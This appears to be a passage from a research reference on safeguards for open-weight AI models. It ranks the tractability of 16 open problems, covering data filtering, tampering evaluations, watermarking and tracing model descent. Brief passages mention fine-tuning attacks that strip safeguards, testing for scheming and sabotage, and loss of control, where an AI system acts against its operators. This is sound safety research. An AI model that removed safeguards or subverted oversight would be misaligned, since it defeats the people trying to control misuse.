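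Thinking Machines then explained its policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). At each stage, it intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The earlier stages can include a monitored API, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and access for vetted people who work on defence. To assess Inkling, the company ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst case. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. OpenAI used the same relative standard, and Thinking Machines agrees that meeting it is not sufficient.

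None of these stages requires splitting or encrypting the model. Casper and colleagues leave such stages out of the agenda because they see no technical problem in a beta test that is specific to open weights. They also argue that a developer who offers hosted fine-tuning as a stage will usually want to allow harmful training data, to observe realistic misuse. But an attacker who expects to download the weights soon has little reason to misbehave under observation, so a trial period with little misuse is weak evidence that a model is safe.

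The trial period can also be very short. When Thinking Machines published *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* on 5 November 2026, it offered its next model only through Tinker, its service for running and fine-tuning models. It planned to release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week may be enough for the tests, but it leaves little time to learn what people will do with the model.

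### Tracing models after release

Once copies of a model are circulating, a researcher may want to know which model a file came from and how it has been changed. Knowing this would help show how far a model has spread and whether people are following its licence, though it would not stop misuse.

A watermark is an identifier that the developer adds in advance. Some watermarks slightly bias a model's choice of words so that a detector can recognise its text. If the bias comes from the program that runs the model, a user with the weights can avoid it by running a different program, so the watermark has to be in the weights. A developer can train the model to behave in an unusual way that identifies it, or spread a faint pattern of noise across the weights.

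Problem 14 is to make these marks last. People routinely quantize, fine-tune, merge and prune open models, and any of these changes can make watermarks in a model's text undetectable. Noise patterns in the parameters can be harder to remove, but they can still be lost through a combination of modifications or through distillation, which produces a new model with its own weights. Developers also want a mark that is hard to notice and doesn't affect the model's behaviour, which conflicts with making it hard to remove. Casper and colleagues found no standard benchmark for testing marks against realistic sequences of modifications, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning.

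Heritage inference compares models' weights for similarities that suggest shared ancestry, so it doesn't require the models to be marked. Researchers have used it to reconstruct family trees of models. Statistical tests can also assess whether two models were trained independently, and testing one pair takes little compute.

Problem 15 is difficult because there are so many pairs of models to compare. A set of *n* models contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the roughly 7,000 models that Casper counted as having no safeguards would alone need about 24.5 million comparisons. A platform may receive thousands of new models a day and would have to compare each with every earlier one. Even a test that wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce thousands of false links. Comparing each upload only with well-known original models would require far fewer comparisons, but it would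 not identify the intermediate models.

Existing methods also tend to assume that each model has a single parent. They don't handle merged models, which are increasingly common, or measure how much each parent contributed. Distilled models are also hard to trace, because they may have a different architecture from the original. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that works without access to the weights and might solve this. People who deliberately disguise a model's origin are another problem, and they are the ones safety researchers would most want to trace.

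Proof of training, the subject of problem 16, would let a developer demonstrate how it made a model. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could prove to outsiders, for example, that it had excluded certain harmful data without showing them the training corpus. These proofs currently require too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. The methods also work best for simple properties, such as whether particular data was included, and many safety techniques are hard to state precisely enough to prove. Casper and colleagues again expect niche uses at best. A proof about the original model also would not cover changes someone later made to a copy.

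## Which problems look tractable, and how does the paper help a researcher choose?

Casper and colleagues do not rank their 16 problems or estimate the resources they require, so the judgements here are this reference's own. For a small research team, tampering evaluations (problems 7 to 9) look like the best place to start, because the experiments need fairly few resources and give results within days. Data filtering may well matter more, but most studies of it involve training models from scratch.

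### What the authors and UK AISI have said

Casper and colleagues make a few remarks about prospects, most of them discouraging. They expect hardware locking, homomorphic encryption and proof of training to have only niche uses. They write that tracing model descent across a whole platform is "not tractable" with current infrastructure and methods. They also suspect that further training may never fully remove some kinds of knowledge from a finished model.

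Casper was more optimistic in his talk, saying that the field had plenty of "low and mid hanging fruit", though he didn't say which problems he meant. He said that progress on tamper resistance added after pretraining had been very limited and that the task was now "resuscitating this field", although he expected progress soon. He thought the problem with tampering evaluations was partly that few developers run them and partly that researchers don't know which ones are best.

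In August 2025, UK AISI published its safeguards team's best guesses about which techniques matter. The team put training data curation among the most important for reducing risk, and full-access audits among the most important for measuring it. In these audits, outsiders get the weights and can test how the model behaves after fine-tuning. For provenance, the team expected the main barrier to be getting distribution platforms to build in the methods, which a better algorithm would not fix.

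These opinions overlap a good deal. Some of the agenda's authors work at UK AISI, which also took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study. UK AISI was rating importance, and an important problem can still be a bad choice for someone with a small budget.

### What developers disclosed in 2025

The agenda's survey gives some evidence about which areas developers neglect. Among organisations that had released a foundation model in 2025, Casper and colleagues chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October. They read the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model and recorded how much space it devoted to discussing each of the agenda's five categories as a safety measure.

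Six of the ten mentioned data curation. Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and IBM gave it a section for Granite 3.3. Some of the six described data for later training stages rather than the pretraining filters that seem to give durable protection. Only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation, for gpt-oss. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance.

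The survey also covers image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes. The paper's text refers to five of these, but its table adds a sixth, Stable Video Diffusion. The table records a mention of data curation for FLUX and Wan, and its other categories are blank for all six models.

A developer that doesn't mention a technique may have used it without reporting it, or may have found no method good enough to use. The survey is therefore good evidence that developers disclosed little, but weaker evidence that they did little. It also didn't assess whether the reported measures worked. A blank in the survey could mean that few researchers are working on a problem, but it could equally mean that nobody would adopt the results.

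### Whether 2026 releases disclose more

Thinking Machines, for example, reported adversarial fine-tuning of Inkling and named its four outside testers. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's dual-use risks. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai opened wider access and an API, and finally it released the weights. This account comes from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

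Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, filtered cybersecurity data out of the training corpus of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the environments it used for reinforcement learning. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, the model scored 81% on Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still did better than the previous Kimi.

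This is directly relevant to problem 1, because hacking was the case where Casper and colleagues could not tell whether filtering would work. The effect was modest, and Moonshot's comparison of two versions of its own model doesn't show how easily someone could restore the lost skill by fine-tuning.

Three releases that stand out for their disclosures show that companies competing near the frontier will sometimes use data curation, tampering evaluations and staged release, but they aren't evidence of what the average developer does.

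### Sorting the problems

The entries in the table below are this reference's inferences, and someone who works on one of these problems might reasonably change several. "Low" cost means that a useful experiment takes a day or two on eight GPUs, "medium" means up to a few weeks, and "high" means more than that or that the experiment needs specialised equipment. A measure is "partial" if researchers accept it for some of the problem.

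| Problem | Cost | Feedback | Agreed measure | Cooperation needed | Likely adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filtering by type of harm | High | Weeks | Partial | None | Developers |
| 2. Filtering at scale | High | Weeks | Partial | Developer, for the largest models | Developers |
| 3. Abilities from harmless data | Medium | Days to weeks | None | None | Developers |
| 4. Lasting unlearning | Medium | Days | Partial | None | Developers |
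| 5. False beliefs | Medium | Days | None | None | Unclear |
| 6. Looking up harmful information | Low | Days | None | None | Developers |
| 7. Common tampering tests | Medium | Days | Partial | None | Developers, government testers |
| 8. Worst-case modifications | Low | Hours | Partial | None | Developers, government testers |
| 9. Efficient search for attacks | Medium | Hours | Partial | None | Developers, government testers |
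| 10. Testing thousands of models | High | Weeks | None | Platform | Platforms |
| 11. Reconstructing hidden layers | Medium | Days | None | None | Unclear |
| 12. Faster split models | Low | Hours | Yes (delay and cost) | None | Unclear |
| 13. Hardware locks, encryption | High | Months | Partial | Hardware makers | Niche users |
| 14. Durable watermarks | Low | Hours | None | None | Developers |
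| 15. Tracing descent | Low per pair | Minutes | Partial | Platform, at full scale | Platforms |
| 16. Proof of training | High | Weeks | Yes (cost of a proof) | Developer | Niche users |

Problems 7 to 9 do well on nearly every criterion. TamperBench provides public software to build on, the models are free to download, and developers such as Thinking Machines have already shown they will run such tests.

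Problem 6 may be the most overlooked. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, so a researcher could give filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and compare them on realistic tasks without training anything. But those models are small and lack chat training, so they may be too weak for the longer tasks that matter most.

Problem 4 is easy to work on but hard to solve. Researchers can test an unlearning method in days, but other people soon broke many of the methods they produced. DETER, which suppresses knowledge during pretraining, suggests that the better methods may take more resources to study.

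Anyone can study split models by cutting an open model in two and measuring the delay or trying to reconstruct the missing half, but it isn't clear who would use the results. Z.ai and Thinking Machines both staged their releases with ordinary APIs instead. Problems 13 and 16 come last because the experiments are expensive and even Casper and colleagues expect few uses.

### A worked choice: eight GPUs and six months

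Suppose a student has eight data-centre GPUs for six months, or about 35,000 GPU-hours, and is choosing between a filtering study, a tampering benchmark and heritage inference. The estimates here are also this report's own.

Repeating *Deep Ignorance* at full size is out of the question. One of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained takes roughly 15,800 GPU-hours, so a filtered model and an unfiltered one for comparison would use about 90% of the budget. One failed run would end the project. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is far cheaper:

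6 × 1 billion × 20 billion = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 83 GPU-hours, or half a day on all eight GPUs. The student could train dozens of such models, as Rathi and Radford did in their study of token-level filtering. But models this small know little about hazardous subjects even without filtering, so the student would have to use a harmless stand-in such as medicine. The student also wouldn't know whether the result held for larger models.

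A tampering benchmark suits the budget better. Assuming one GPU-hour per trial, the 360 trials that TamperBench runs on a model would take 45 hours on eight GPUs. The student could add some modifications that TamperBench lacks, such as pruning, quantization and distillation, and run them on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models as well as on models with unlearning applied afterwards. Pruning or quantizing a model might restore knowledge that training had only suppressed, though it should not restore knowledge the model never learned. The student would need to measure hazardous knowledge, since TamperBench's published scores measure refusals.

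Heritage inference hardly needs the GPUs. Storage is the bottleneck, because 7,000 models of 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would fill about 112 terabytes. A better project would be to merge models from known parents in known proportions and check whether a method can recover both. Merging is simple arithmetic on the weights, so the student could make hundreds of test cases with little compute and would know the correct parents and proportions for each. Existing methods mostly assume a single parent, so even a partial success would be new. The method's practical value would depend on a platform adopting it.

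The tampering benchmark is the best choice for most students. It should produce a first result within a month, and a negative result would still be useful. Someone who already knows how to pretrain models might do better with a small filtering study. Heritage inference is worth considering for someone with few GPUs or a contact at Hugging Face.

The agenda would help this student mainly by pointing to specific gaps, such as the untested modifications and the lack of methods for merged models. It doesn't estimate how many groups are working on each problem. Parts of it are out of date, since TamperBench, token-level filtering and DETER all appeared after the first version.

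### Who has taken up the agenda

The clearest sign of funding is Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, which offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models and cites the agenda under tamper-resistant training. The company also wants work on classifiers for hazardous data, on what a model can still learn from data that passes a filter, and on estimating worst-case and added risk. It suggests studying whether small, cheap experiments can predict results at larger scale. If they can, nearly all the expensive problems would become more tractable.

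The suggested topics do not include split deployment, watermarking or heritage inference, though the company says its list isn't exhaustive. The credits are for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, so they suit tampering research much better than filtering studies that train models from scratch.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the agenda repeatedly, including on the point that building and evaluating durable safeguards is still an open problem. Z.ai helped write the framework, so at least one major developer has engaged with these ideas. Casper gave feedback on the framework, according to its acknowledgements, so it is not a fully independent endorsement.

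Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety gives a rough idea of the field's size. It lists 5 papers and 10 to 100 full-time workers for reducing harm from open weights, 4 papers and 10 to 50 workers for data filtering, and 18 papers and 10 to 50 workers for unlearning. The same people appear in several entries, so the numbers can't be added up. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and left out most work on misuse. The review describes the field around the time the agenda appeared, so it can't be used to measure the agenda's influence.

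Some of the agenda's authors contributed to later work, including TamperBench. O'Brien, the agenda's second author, and three colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research trained models on data filtered to remove information about how an AI system might subvert human oversight. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subversion but preserved their general knowledge of machine learning. The main obstacle to filtering studies is the gap in computing resources between the large laboratories and independent researchers, and O'Brien has also written about how philanthropists could narrow it.

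Other groups have worked on the same problems, including Rathi and Radford on token-level filtering and Glarou and Jaggi on DETER. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of new papers, describes another result relevant to problem 3. Fine-tuning open models on harmless answers from safeguarded closed models recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful capabilities. The problems therefore interest people outside the original group, though the agenda didn't necessarily prompt their work. The token-level study was probably already under way when Casper announced the agenda, since it appeared only two months later.

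### Objections to the agenda

Developers may not adopt the safeguards. A company that filters its data pays for the filtering and may lose some useful capability, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Casper and colleagues accept that private companies have limited incentives to develop safeguards, and that the work may be risky for researchers and bring them little reward. They add that some major developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of outside safety testing. In 2025, Arb Research wrote that Chinese companies "don't attempt to be safe" and publish weights as soon as they finish training.

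Moonshot's filtering and Z.ai's staged release show that this is no longer true of every Chinese company. The harder part of the objection is that an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. If only the leading developers adopt a defence, it delays attackers only until a less careful developer catches up, which could happen within months.

It is also uncertain how much danger open models add. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. An attacker who could use the US models freely would have little reason to choose Kimi, but their developers can block requests and close accounts. The gap in scores therefore overstates the difference in what an attacker can do. Uncertainty about the added danger is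 a stronger argument against expensive defences than against tampering evaluations, which are needed to find out whether the added risk is large.

Another complaint is that work on open models concentrates on misuse and neglects loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a post from earlier in 2025, points out that most control research assumes an operator who takes basic precautions, while someone running a downloaded model might take none. Researchers the author interviewed mostly replied that dangerous behaviour would appear first inside the large laboratories, giving everyone else time to react. The author doubts that laboratories would report it promptly, that experts would agree on what counted as serious, or that every developer would then stop releasing weights.

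The post assumed that open models were about a year behind. The lag is now shorter, which strengthens its argument. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* nevertheless leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Such evidence is indeed lacking, but hardly anyone has looked for it. Some of the agenda's methods would also apply to loss of control. O'Brien's new study applies filtering to this risk, and Apollo Research tested Inkling for it before release.

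Policy and preparation might also do more good than technical safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release, chosen based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai treats society's resilience as part of the risk threshold, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society and too dangerous elsewhere. Its examples of resilience include better cybersecurity and mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. Unlike anything in the agenda, these measures still work when a developer ignores safety altogether. Tiered release, however, depends on the agenda's research, since a developer can't demonstrate that an open model is safe without testing what happens when people modify it.

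Finally, research on partial safeguards could do harm by making a risky release look responsible. Casper and colleagues briefly warn about "safety washing". A modest result can easily sound reassuring. For example, the AsiaOne headline *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) is accurate, but the new model is better at hacking than the one it replaced. If a company publishes weights only because it has a filter, the filter could increase the total risk. Researchers can make this less likely by reporting, alongside the main result, the attack that defeated their defence with the fewest resources.
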